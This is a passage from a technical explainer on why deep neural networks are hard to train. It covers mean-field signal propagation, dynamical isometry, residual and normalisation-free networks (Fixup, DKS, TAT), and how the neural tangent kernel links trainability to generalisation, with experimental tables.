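Dropout allowed a sharper test of whether stable gradients are enough to make a deep network trainable. It sets a random selection of neurons to zero at each training step, so two copies of the same input no longer produce the same signal. A correlation of 1 is then not a fixed point, so there is no critical line and the depth scale is finite for every initialisation. Gradients can still keep a stable size, yet dropping just 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, as the depth scale for correlations predicted. Training therefore also requires information about the differences between inputs to pass through the network.

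*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) argues that the trainable region begins at a different line, near σ_w² = 1, which meets the critical line only when there are no biases. Part of its argument is that the size of each input's signal settles quickly even when the correlations between inputs persist, so some information is lost. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because a limit of six depth scales describes a band on both sides of the critical line, and for networks of moderate depth this band starts well below the line.

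Mean-field theory explains why some networks fail to fit their training data, but it does not predict the generalisation gap. The networks that trained reached 100% training accuracy on both datasets, but their test accuracy was 98% on MNIST and only 55% on CIFAR-10. Later work by Xiao and colleagues uses the neural tangent kernel to study how generalisation differs between the two phases.

### Dynamical isometry

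The critical line controls only how much a network amplifies small input changes on average. The input-output Jacobian, J, is a matrix that describes how a small change in the input affects the last layer. It is the product of every layer's weight matrix and activation slopes. The singular values of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions, and their mean square is χ₁ᴸ in a network of L layers. On the critical line, this mean is 1 at any depth, but individual singular values can still differ from 1. For example, half of the squared singular values could be 1.9 and the other half 0.1.

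Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values of J are close to 1. Backpropagation then roughly preserves the size of every error signal and the angles between different signals. If the singular values are spread out, the most strongly stretched directions limit the learning rate, as the steep direction did in the two-weight example.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied this condition in 2013 in deep linear networks, which have no activation function. They compared Gaussian weights with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are exactly 1. The number of training epochs needed did not depend on depth with orthogonal weights, but it did with Gaussian weights, even though the squared singular values of their product also averaged 1.

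Pennington and colleagues extended the analysis to nonlinear networks of infinite width. They calculated the spread of the squared singular values for activation functions whose slope is always 0 or 1. If p is the fraction of neurons with slope 1, the variance on the critical line is L/p for Gaussian weights and about L(1 − p)/p for orthogonal weights. The rectifier has p = 0.5 whatever the initialisation. The hard tanh, which leaves inputs between −1 and 1 unchanged and is flat outside that range, can have p as close to 1 as desired if the signal is small. For 200 layers, the formulas give these variances:

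| Activation function | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rectifier, p = 0.5 | 400 | 200 |
| Hard tanh, p = 0.995 | 201 | 1 |

Networks come close to isometry only when they combine orthogonal weights with an almost linear activation function. Very deep rectifier networks cannot achieve it, even with orthogonal weights.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested whether closeness to isometry affects training, using networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons. All the networks started on the critical line, and a grid search chose the learning rate for each combination of network and optimiser. Tanh networks with orthogonal weights and σ_w² = 1.05, which were the closest to isometry, learned several orders of magnitude faster than rectifier networks. In these tanh networks, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights affected speed much more than the choice among four optimisers.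 Further runs with orthogonal tanh networks showed that the number of steps needed to reach 25% accuracy grew only as the square root of depth. Networks closer to isometry learned faster because they tolerated larger learning rates.

Learning speed and test accuracy were both highest when q* was small but not zero, so perfect isometry at the start was not the best choice. This setting also kept the singular values closest together later in training. Easier optimisation and better final performance went together here, but we cannot tell from higher test accuracy alone whether the network fitted its training data better or had a smaller generalisation gap.

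The best q* is a compromise, because a small signal passes through the network with little distortion but makes it nearly linear at initialisation, while a larger one lets it compute more complicated functions but makes different inputs more alike. Caesar estimated how much information about the similarity of two inputs survives in random tanh networks. Over 40 layers, this information stayed constant up to a q* of about 0.1 to 0.3 and then fell. The resulting rule sets q* to 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96 layers, so deeper networks should start closer to linear.

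### Residual connections

With skip connections, signals change much more slowly with depth. In *Mean Field Residual Networks*, Yang and Schoenholz (2017) found that, for tanh and some variants of the rectifier, correlations between inputs in these networks approach their fixed point as a power of the depth instead of exponentially. The network still drifts away from the edge of chaos, but slowly enough to stay near it at the depths people normally use.

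Gradients can grow in these networks but cannot vanish. With tanh, they grow exponentially in the square root of the depth. Each block adds a signal of limited size, so the variance of the total grows in proportion to depth. As it grows, more neurons lie on the flat parts of tanh, and the fraction that still respond at layer l falls roughly as 1/√l. The gradient grows by about that fraction at each layer, and adding up 1/√l over L layers gives a total proportional to √L. If all the constants were 1, squared gradients would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over 100 layers. Exponential growth in depth itself would give a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³.

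In experiments on MNIST, quantities calculated at initialisation predicted quite accurately which residual networks would do best on the test set. For tanh networks, the deciding quantity was how much the gradient grew, and less growth was better. For rectifier networks, it was how far the network pushed two inputs apart, and a greater distance was better as long as the numbers did not become too large for the computer to handle. The best initial variance also depended on depth, so the initialisations of Glorot and Bengio and of He and colleagues are not optimal for these networks. The experiments used simplified networks without convolutions or batch normalisation.

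### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activations to a fixed variance, so the initial weight variance no longer affects the signal. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that it also makes gradients explode exponentially with depth in very wide, fully connected networks without skip connections. No choice of weight variance or activation function prevents this, but making the activation function more linear at initialisation slows the explosion and allows somewhat deeper networks to train.

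The explosion matters mainly at great depth, so it is compatible with the success of batch normalisation in practice. Yang and colleagues found that a single step of gradient descent made the gradients in different layers much more similar in size, provided they were not so large at first that the computation broke down. This was enough to train shallower networks adequately. Very deep networks with batch normalisation usually also have skip connections. *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that the two together avoid the layer-by-layer multiplication that harms plain networks.

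Gradient explosion is probably not the main cause of the degradation problem. He and colleagues observed the problem in plain networks with batch normalisation, whose gradients were neither too large nor too small.

Yang and colleagues also ask whether a new component improves generalisation or only increases the share of settings at which the network generalises well, a question that applies to every comparison of architectures. Mean-field theory can help answer this by predicting which settings should work, so that each architecture can start from a good one.

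### Networks of finite width

The recursions are exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a layer of N neurons, the average fluctuates by a relative amount of about 1/√N, and *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that the resulting errors accumulate roughly in proportion to depth divided by width. A network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons should follow the theory closely, while one with 100 layers of 50 neurons may not.

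The fluctuations also shift the critical line. Caesar gives the example of a layer that multiplies a squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean over many networks stays constant because a few networks have large distances. In a typical network the distance shrinks, because there are about as many factors of 0.9 as of 1.1 and each such pair multiplies the distance by 0.99. To keep it constant, the weights have to be slightly larger than in the infinite-width theory. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, the correction to σ_w² is about 8/N. In a network of width 64, the median squared gradient falls to 0.08 of its initial value over 96 layers on the uncorrected critical line, but only to 0.83 on the corrected line.

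Caesar then trained 100 tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs with each of several initialisations, after choosing a learning rate for each. The networks had no skip connections or normalisation. These are the mean test accuracies:

| Weights | Initialisation | 32 layers (%) | 96 layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | σ_w² = 1/3 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Gaussian | σ_w² = 1 | 94.4 | 71.3 |
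| Gaussian | σ_w² = 2 | 93.9 | 56.7 |
| Gaussian | critical line, infinite width | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian | critical line, corrected for width | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| Orthogonal | σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Orthogonal | critical line, infinite width | 95.8 | 95.5 |

Correcting for width made no clear difference to accuracy, so the infinite-width theory was good enough here even for networks deeper than they were wide. Most of the improvement came from choosing a suitable q* and scaling the first layer so that the signal started at that value.

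These results are better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of plain and residual networks, because at each depth only the initialisation and learning rate differ. With 32 layers, the Gaussian networks that trained at all finished within 1.3 points of each other, although some needed 60% more steps than others to reach 85% training accuracy. With 96 layers, the harder initialisations did much worse. Only 10 of the 100 networks with Gaussian weights and σ_w² = 1 reached 85% training accuracy, so this group's low test accuracy came mainly from failing to fit the training data in two epochs.

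### A fractal boundary

In the infinite-width theory, a smooth curve separates order from chaos. D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, mapped the boundary for random networks with 1,000 layers of 100 neurons and found that it is fractal, with more detail appearing each time they zoomed in. They estimated its dimension at about 1.85, between that of a smooth curve (1) and a filled area (2). In wider networks, the boundary was closer to the smooth curve.

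The boundary between successful and failed training is also fractal. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained small networks with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, usually varying the learning rates of the two layers, and recorded whether the loss converged or diverged. The boundary had fine structure across more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports similar boundaries in transformers. Fractal boundaries don't require a deep network or a complicated loss. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) produced them by adding a cosine ripple to simple loss functions, once the ripple was large enough to make the loss curve downwards in places.

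Mean-field theory can still roughly locate the trainable region. Near the boundary, however, a tiny change in a setting can determine whether a run succeeds, so comparing networks using one run of each is unreliable. This matters in practice because, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the best settings are often near the edge of instability.

### The other mean-field theory

Signal propagation theory describes a network before training, and its predictions can become outdated once the weights change. A single training step greatly changed the gradients in networks with batch normalisation. Dynamical isometry lasted longer, but the singular values still spread out as training went on.

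A different theory, also called mean-field, describes training itself. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen developed it for networks with one hidden layer in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018). The output of such a network is an average over its neurons:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ_i a_i φ(w_i · x)

where w_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i and a_i is its outgoing weight. As N grows, the identity of each neuron stops mattering, and the theory follows how the distribution of weights over all neurons changes during training.

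In signal propagation theory, the typical weight has a size proportional to 1/√N, and in the usual infinite-width limit each neuron's features barely change during training, so a fixed neural tangent kernel can describe the whole run. The mean-field theory of feature learning uses a factor of 1/N instead. Each neuron then has so little influence that its weights must move substantially to change the output, so the network learns new features. Sohl-Dickstein's fractal experiments used this 1/N scaling, and "mean field" in that paper refers to this theory rather than the one about ordered and chaotic phases.

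## If a hard network is made easy to train, does it catch up?

A plain network that is made easy to train recovers most of its lost test accuracy but usually stays a little behind a residual network of the same depth. Researchers have tested this by changing the initial weights or activation functions of deep networks while leaving out the skip connections or normalisation that normally make them trainable. On ImageNet, better activation functions, a stronger optimiser and longer training together reduced the gap between plain and residual networks from 12.6 to 0.6 points at 50 layers, and from 36.3 to 1.7 points at 101 layers.

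### Plain networks with 10,000 layers

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended mean-field theory to convolutional networks and trained some with up to 10,000 layers. The networks used tanh activations, were initialised on the critical line, and had no skip connections or batch normalisation.

Delta-Orthogonal initialisation sets every weight in a filter to zero except those at its centre, which form an orthogonal matrix. At the start of training, the layers therefore don't mix signals from neighbouring positions in the image. Deeper networks did not need more epochs to train, and a 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

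The orthogonal weights made training faster. In a 4,000-layer network on MNIST, they gave 95% accuracy after 10,000 steps, while Gaussian weights of the same variance gave less than 60% after 90,000.

An orthogonal initialisation that spreads the weights evenly over the filter made very deep networks trainable, but test accuracy fell with depth. On CIFAR-10, all the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained to completion reached 100% training accuracy, yet a 2,048-layer network reached only about 70% test accuracy, and the deepest did barely better than a fully connected network. Test accuracy probably fell because averaging over neighbouring positions at every layer removes spatial detail. Concentrating the weights at the centre of the filter avoided this decline, so the choice of initialisation affected generalisation even though both initialisations solved the optimisation problem.

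Even with the better initialisation, extra depth stopped helping after tens or hundreds of layers. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalisation probably improve the class of functions a network favours, as well as making it easier to train. The 82% understates what plain networks can do, because Xiao and colleagues shrank the images early in the network to save computation and used no learning-rate decay. A 50-layer network without the early shrinking reached 89.9%, about as good as the best tanh result they could find.

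### Residual networks without normalisation

Without normalisation, the signal in a deep network with skip connections grows exponentially with the number of blocks, so skip connections alone do not make the network easy to train. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, prevented this growth with smaller initial weights rather than normalisation.

Their aim was for one training step to change the network's output by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, whatever the depth. The updates to different blocks push the output in similar directions and add up, so each of L blocks should contribute about η/L. Suppose a block has m layers, with the last set to zero and the others scaled by a. The first step then changes the block's output in proportion to η × a²⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾, and setting this equal to η/L gives

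a = L^(−1/(2m − 2))

A standard 50-layer residual network has 16 blocks of three layers, so a is 0.5. Fixup also initialises the final classification layer to zero and adds a few trainable scalars that scale and shift the signals.

With Fixup, residual networks trained at the same learning rate as with batch normalisation. This held even for 10,000 layers, but Hongyi Zhang and colleagues ran that test for only one epoch, so it says little about final performance. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, they report these test errors:

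| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Glorot and Bengio's initialisation | 31.5 |
| Fixup | 27.6 |
| Fixup with Mixup | 24.0 |
| Batch normalisation | 23.6 |
| Batch normalisation with Mixup | 23.3 |

Fixup removed 3.9 points of the 7.9-point gap between the standard initialisation and batch normalisation. The other 4 points came from overfitting rather than poor optimisation, since the Fixup network had a considerably lower training error than the normalised one. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, removed most of the remaining gap. The result for the standard initialisation comes from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the 3.9-point improvement.

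On CIFAR-10, strong regularisation closed the gap. Wide residual networks trained with Mixup and Cutout (which hides part of each image) had a test error of 2.3% with Fixup and 2.5% with batch normalisation. In machine translation, where the models already used dropout, Fixup matched or slightly beat layer normalisation without extra regularisation.

This agrees with the evidence that batch normalisation limits overfitting as well as easing optimisation. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) notes that Brock and colleagues also used extensive data augmentation and regularisation in their 2021 recipe for high-performing residual networks without normalisation.

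### Deep Kernel Shaping

Fixup keeps the skip connections. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) removed them as well as the normalisation layers in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping (DKS), controls the network's kernel at initialisation. The kernel measures how similar the network's outputs are for each pair of inputs.

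Initialising a deep network on the critical line does not fully prevent this kernel from degrading. In a plain 100-layer rectifier network, two inputs with any similarity between −1 and 1 produce outputs with a similarity between 0.996 and 1, so the outputs retain almost no information about how the inputs differ. A 152-layer residual network compresses the same range much less, to between 0.94 and 1.

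Like mean-field theory, DKS follows the size q of a signal and the similarity c of two signals from layer to layer. Let Q and C be the functions that give their values after a layer from their values before it. In a plain network with L layers, DKS requires every layer to satisfy four conditions:

- Q(1) = 1, so a signal of size 1 keeps that size.
- Q′(1) = 1, so small errors in the size neither grow nor shrink.
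- C(0) = 0, so unrelated inputs stay unrelated.
- C′(1) = s^(1/L), so the similarity function of the whole network has slope s at c = 1.

For inputs with positive similarity, the last two conditions keep the output similarity close to the input similarity. The curve relating the two runs from 0 to 1 and bends only upwards, so it cannot fall far below a straight line if its final slope is modest.

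The slope s must be above 1, because a value of exactly 1 would make every layer linear. Values very close to 1 are also bad, because the weights would have to change enormously before the network could compute anything nonlinear. Martens and colleagues used s = 1.5, which for 100 layers gives each layer a slope of about 1.004. This puts the network slightly on the chaotic side of the critical line, at a distance that depends on its depth.

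To meet the four conditions, DKS replaces each activation function φ with

φ̂(u) = γ(φ(αu + β) + δ)

The four constants are calculated before training and stay fixed. For tanh in a 100-layer network, α is about 0.09 and γ is about 14.9. The network therefore uses a small, nearly straight part of the tanh curve, enlarged so that its slope at zero is about 1. The layers before and after could absorb the four constants into their weights and biases, so the network can represent exactly the same functions as it could without them.

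### Matching the speed but not the accuracy

Martens and colleagues compared standard 101-layer residual networks on ImageNet with plain versions that had neither skip connections nor batch normalisation. An automatic search adjusted the learning rate during training for each method, so poor tuning is less likely to explain the differences than in earlier comparisons. They trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the minibatch form of gradient descent, and with K-FAC, a second-order optimiser. K-FAC estimates the curvature of the loss and takes larger steps in flat directions, so a large condition number slows it less than SGD.

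With K-FAC, plain DKS networks fitted the training data in as few steps as standard residual networks. Plain networks without DKS remained slower even with K-FAC. The plain DKS networks still had test accuracy a few points below that of the residual networks because they overfitted more. Martens and colleagues suggest that losing the noise from batch normalisation, or a subtle change in which functions the network tends to learn, could be responsible.

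With SGD, plain DKS networks trained more slowly than residual networks. They also underfitted, which made the difference in test accuracy larger. Adding skip connections restored the training speed of networks that used rectifiers or softplus, a smooth version of the rectifier.

Another experiment separated the function a network computes from how easily an optimiser can change it. Martens and colleagues built the constants into the initial weights and biases instead of the activation functions, so the network initially computed the same function. K-FAC trained both versions about equally well, but SGD did much worse with the constants in the weights, so a good kernel at initialisation is not enough for SGD.

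A slope of 1.5 gave the fastest training, but somewhat smaller values, such as 1.1, gave slightly better test accuracy. Martens and colleagues think the smaller slope may favour more linear solutions. However, a slope extremely close to 1 made training very slow.

### Tailored rectifiers

DKS works less well with rectifiers because scaling the input of a rectifier has the same effect as scaling its output. This makes one of the four constants redundant, so the method can enforce only three of its conditions. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (Zhang, Botev and Martens, 2022) introduced Tailored Activation Transformation (TAT) to solve this problem.

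For rectifiers, TAT uses a leaky version that multiplies negative inputs by a small slope a instead of setting them to zero:

φ(x) = √(2/(1 + a²)) × (x if x > 0, otherwise ax)

The factor in front keeps the signal at a constant size. The function is the ordinary rectifier when a = 0 and linear when a = 1. TAT chooses a for the depth of the network so that two unrelated inputs have a similarity of 0.9 or 0.95 at the last layer. A very deep network then transforms similarities much as a shallow one does. Guodong Zhang and colleagues also prove that a plain network with this activation function has the same similarity function at initialisation as a particular residual network of the same depth.

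They trained plain networks and standard residual networks on ImageNet and measured these validation accuracies. The ordinary rectifier networks start on the critical line.

| Layers | Optimiser | Epochs | Plain, ordinary rectifier (%) | Plain, TAT (%) | Residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | SGD | 90 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| 50 | SGD | 180 | – | 72.3 | 76.6 |
| 50 | K-FAC | 90 | 72.6 | 74.6 | 76.4 |
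| 50 | K-FAC | 180 | – | 76.0 | 76.6 |
| 101 | SGD | 90 | 41.6 | 70.0 | 77.9 |
| 101 | SGD | 180 | – | 73.8 | 77.6 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 90 | 71.8 | 74.2 | 77.8 |
| 101 | K-FAC | 180 | – | 75.9 | 77.6 |

Batch normalisation could not replace TAT in the deeper plain network. With SGD, it raised accuracy from 63.7% to 72.6% in the ordinary 50-layer network, but only from 41.6% to 43.4% in the 101-layer network.

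TAT did slightly better than DKS in the same experiments. With K-FAC and 90 epochs, plain softplus networks with DKS reached 74.3% at 50 layers and 73.9% at 101, just 0.3 points below TAT. Without dropout, TAT's lead at 101 layers grew to 1.1 points, so TAT may help partly by reducing overfitting.

*Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) randomly assigns each neuron one of two smooth activation functions, tanh or Swish. With the right proportion of each, the signal's variance stays constant with depth. The mixture also made networks less prone to memorising wrong labels, so this change again affected more than trainability.

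Researchers have begun to apply similar ideas to transformers. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) removes skip connections from part of an image-generating transformer, using an initialisation similar to that of Martens and colleagues. However, *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that very deep transformers without skip connections are still difficult to train.

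### How much of the deficit was optimisation?

In the TAT experiments, the ordinary 101-layer plain network trained with SGD was 36.3 points less accurate than the residual network. Switching to K-FAC raised its accuracy by 30.2 points without changing the architecture or the initial weights. TAT raised it by 28.4 points with SGD. Using both raised it by 32.6 points, far less than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that they mostly fixed the same problem. An optimiser can also affect generalisation, but a 30-point gain in a network that had barely learned is much more likely to come from better fitting.

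Longer training removed more of the plain networks' deficit. With K-FAC and TAT, training for 180 epochs instead of 90 reduced it from 1.8 to 0.6 points at 50 layers and from 3.6 to 1.7 at 101. The residual networks hardly changed, so they had probably finished learning while the plain ones had not. SGD could match K-FAC on the 50-layer plain network, but needed just over twice as many epochs. SGD was slow partly because it used batches of 1,024 images. With batches of 128, it reached 72.7% in 90 epochs instead of 71.0%.

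Better optimisation and longer training therefore removed about 95% of the original deficit at both depths. The reduction was smaller when measured from the ordinary plain networks trained with K-FAC. From that starting point, the deficit fell by 84% at 50 layers (from 3.8 to 0.6 points) and by 72% at 101 layers (from 6.0 to 1.7 points). All these figures are rough estimates of the role of optimisation, because they come from validation accuracy and TAT may also have reduced overfitting.

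The plain networks' remaining deficit is larger when the residual networks also use TAT. Without normalisation, these residual networks reached 77.0% accuracy at 50 layers and 78.4% at 101 after 180 epochs with K-FAC, which was 1.0 and 2.5 points above the plain networks. TAT largely prevented the extra layers from hurting the plain networks, but their accuracy stayed at about 76%, while the residual networks improved with depth.

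Missing normalisation cannot explain the remaining gap, because neither kind of network used it. The evidence on skip connections is mixed. Martens and colleagues found that adding them to DKS networks trained with K-FAC barely improved test accuracy, except with rectifiers. But Guodong Zhang and colleagues found that they added 2 points for 50-layer softplus networks with DKS.

Plain networks may also need more neurons to represent the same functions. *Can an MLP Absorb Its Own Skip Connection Exactly?* (2026) shows that if a block has N hidden neurons and a skip connection that carries d numbers, a block without the skip generally needs N + d hidden neurons to compute the same function. The single-layer skips that Yu and Tomasi studied are different, because a plain layer can absorb them without extra neurons. Guodong Zhang and colleagues found that widening their 101-layer plain networks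 narrowed the gap further, which may reflect this need for more neurons, but extra width can also make training easier.

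## Can a network train perfectly and still fail on new data?

A network can fit every training example and still do no better than chance on new ones. Theory predicts this for very wide, very deep networks that start in the chaotic phase, and experimental results match the prediction. In that theory, the settings that make deep networks easiest to train also make them generalise worst. Ordinary networks can also fit their training data perfectly and fail on new data if the training labels are random or training starts from a bad set of weights.

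### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 after giving every training image a random label. A picture of a frog might become a truck. Such labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. These are the accuracies with true and random labels, without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights):

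| Network | True labels, training (%) | True labels, test (%) | Random labels, training (%) | Random labels, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| Same, without batch normalisation | 100 | 82.00 | 100 | 10.12 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

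Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, with the same learning rates as before. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes, again without retuning.

No network could have generalised from random labels, so the low test accuracy does not indicate a flaw in these architectures. The experiment shows that easy training is poor evidence that a network has learned anything general. The results with true labels are more informative about the choice of architecture. All five networks fitted the training set perfectly, but their test accuracies differed by up to 35 points, so the whole difference is in the generalisation gap.

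Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error using a measure of the model's flexibility, but a network that can fit any labels is too flexible for the bound to be informative. Many newer explanations propose that training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity, a property of a single trained model, with good generalisation. It is therefore still unsettled why networks that fit their training data perfectly so often generalise well.

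### The neural tangent kernel

For very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel (NTK) makes it possible to calculate what a perfect fit will do on new data. If f(x) is the network's output for input x, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, the kernel's entry for two inputs is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

When gradient descent corrects the output for x′, it also shifts the output for x in proportion to Θ(x, x′). A large value means that what the network learns from one input strongly affects its output for the other.

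In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the limit of infinite width it no longer depends on the particular random weights and stays constant during training. With a squared-error loss, training then has an exact solution. Let Y be the training labels, Θ the kernel among the training examples, and Θ_new the kernel between new inputs and training examples. After training for time t with learning rate η, the predictions, averaged over random initialisations, are

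training examples: (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y

new inputs: Θ_new Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) Y

where I is the identity matrix. The expression in brackets grows from zero to I, so the predictions on the training examples approach their labels. Those on new inputs approach Θ_new Θ⁻¹Y. Xiao and colleagues call the matrix Θ_new Θ⁻¹ the mean predictor.

These equations separate the two causes of a bad final result. The condition number κ of Θ determines how long the network takes to fit its training data, and the mean predictor determines what the fitted network does with new inputs. If the mean predictor gives the same output for every new input, the network has learned nothing it can transfer. When the labels average zero, it predicts zero for all new inputs.

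### A kernel with three examples

The two measures can conflict, as a kernel for three training examples shows. Suppose its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are a. It then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 2a, which governs the average of the three predictions, and two of 1 − a, which govern the differences between them.

The labels are 1, −1 and 0. A new input has a kernel value of a + 0.005 with the first example and a with the other two. Because the labels add up to zero, the final prediction for this input is 0.005/(1 − a). The table also shows how many steps it takes to reduce the error to 1% with a learning rate of 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue.

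| a | Eigenvalues | κ | Steps | Prediction for the new input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 298 | about 1,370 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.02, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.03 | 2 | 0.005 |

With a = 0.99, correcting one example moves all three predictions almost equally, so the network is slow to learn how the examples differ. With a = 0.01, correcting one example barely changes the predictions for the others. This makes training fast, but it also means that the network memorises the three answers separately and that its corrections barely affect the prediction for the new input.

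A low condition number does not always mean memorisation. If the new input had a kernel value of 0.9 with the first example, its prediction would be about 0.9 even with a = 0.01. Memorisation also requires new inputs to be as different from the training examples as the training examples are from each other. In the chaotic phase, great depth makes even similar inputs this different.

### What depth does to the kernel

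Xiao and colleagues worked out both measures for very deep tanh-like networks with m training examples. In this table, l is the number of layers and the labels average zero:

| Phase | Condition number | Predictions on new inputs | Largest workable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | grows exponentially with l | keep depending on the input | roughly constant |
| Critical line | approaches (m + 2)/2 | shrink as 1/l | shrinks as 1/l |
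| Chaotic | approaches 1 | shrink exponentially with l | shrinks exponentially with l |

The results follow from a recursion that gives the kernel of each layer in terms of the one before:

Θₗ₊₁(x, x′) = Kₗ₊₁(x, x′) + χ(x, x′) Θₗ(x, x′)

K is the covariance of the two inputs' pre-activations. The factor χ(x, x′) is σ_w² times the average product of the activation slopes for the two inputs. When the inputs are identical, χ(x, x′) equals χ₁, the quantity that distinguishes the phases in mean-field theory.

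In the chaotic phase χ₁ is above 1, so the diagonal entries grow exponentially. For two different inputs, the factor settles at χ_c, which is below 1, and the off-diagonal entries stay finite. If χ₁ is 1.1 and χ_c is 0.9, the diagonal entries are over 100 times as large as the others after 50 layers. The kernel is then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, much like the example with a = 0.01. Predictions on new inputs shrink roughly as l(χ_c/χ₁)ˡ. With these values, and ignoring the factor l, they fall to 37% of their size about every five layers. Xiao and colleagues compare these networks to hash functions, which give unrelated outputs even for similar inputs.

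In the ordered phase, all the kernel's entries approach the same value, as with a = 0.99. The differences between them shrink as lχ₁ˡ, and the condition number grows as the inverse. With χ₁ = 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies it by nearly 100. Predictions remain useful because the mean predictor divides one set of small differences by another that shrinks at the same rate, such as 0.005 by 0.01 in the three-example kernel. A deep ordered network could therefore generalise if training finished, but the time needed grows exponentially with depth.

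On the critical line, the off-diagonal entries approach a third of the diagonal ones as depth grows, and the condition number for 1,000 training examples approaches 501. For rectifier networks at their critical point, the ratio approaches a quarter and the condition number approaches (m + 3)/3, where m is the number of training examples. Adding skip connections to these networks does not change that limit, so in this theory conditioning does not explain the advantage of residual networks.

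The claim that chaotic networks train easily seems to contradict experiments by Schoenholz and colleagues, in which deep networks failed to train on both sides of the critical line. The learning rate probably explains the difference. Chaotic networks need a learning rate that shrinks exponentially with depth, and Schoenholz and colleagues did not adjust theirs to the weight variance.

### The prediction on CIFAR-10

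Xiao and colleagues tested the theory by training finite-width convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a 20 by 20 grid of weight variances and depths. For each combination, they set the learning rate to a tenth of the theoretical maximum, which removes the problem with the earlier experiments.

Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10%, the same as random guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell as depth increased, but the networks generalised better. The theory's depth scales marked where training failed in the ordered phase and where generalisation failed in the chaotic phase.

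Unlike the random-label experiment, this one used true labels, and other networks learn a good deal from them. But it used only 1,000 images, a fiftieth of the usual CIFAR-10 training set, and a small training set is easier to memorise.

Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call overfitting benign when fitting the training data perfectly does little harm to predictions on new data, tempered when it clearly harms those predictions but leaves them roughly right, and catastrophic when it makes them wrong almost everywhere. The chaotic networks are a catastrophic case. A network with 100% training accuracy can therefore be anything from excellent to useless on new data.

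### Pooling and dropout

Two common design choices affect how a network trades conditioning against generalisation. A convolutional network has to turn a grid of positions into a single set of outputs. It can flatten the grid, which keeps each position separate, or use global average pooling, which averages over all d positions.

At great depth, a flattened convolutional network has almost the same kernel as a fully connected one. This helps explain why the very deep plain convolutional networks in the previous section lost accuracy until they were barely better than fully connected ones. Pooling divides the difference between the kernel's diagonal and off-diagonal entries by d. If the off-diagonal values stay the same, pooling with d = 36 raises the condition number of the three-example kernel with a = 0.01 from 1.03 to about 2.1, and raises the prediction for the new input from 0.005 to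 0.18.

Pooling lets somewhat deeper chaotic networks generalise. In the ordered phase and on the critical line, it makes the condition number about d times larger. Pooling is usually the better choice, but in calculations for infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10, flattening gave much higher test accuracy in a band of ordered-phase settings.

Dropout just before the output layer has the opposite effect on conditioning. It enlarges the kernel's diagonal entries and leaves the others unchanged, so the condition number in the ordered phase approaches a finite limit instead of growing exponentially. In the three-example kernel with a = 0.99 and no biases, keeping each neuron with probability 0.8 raises the diagonal from 1 to 1.25. The condition number falls from 298 to about 12, but the prediction for the new input also falls, from 0.5 to 0.02. Dropout in every layer, by contrast, limited the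 trainable depth in the mean-field experiments.

### Where the kernel theory stops working

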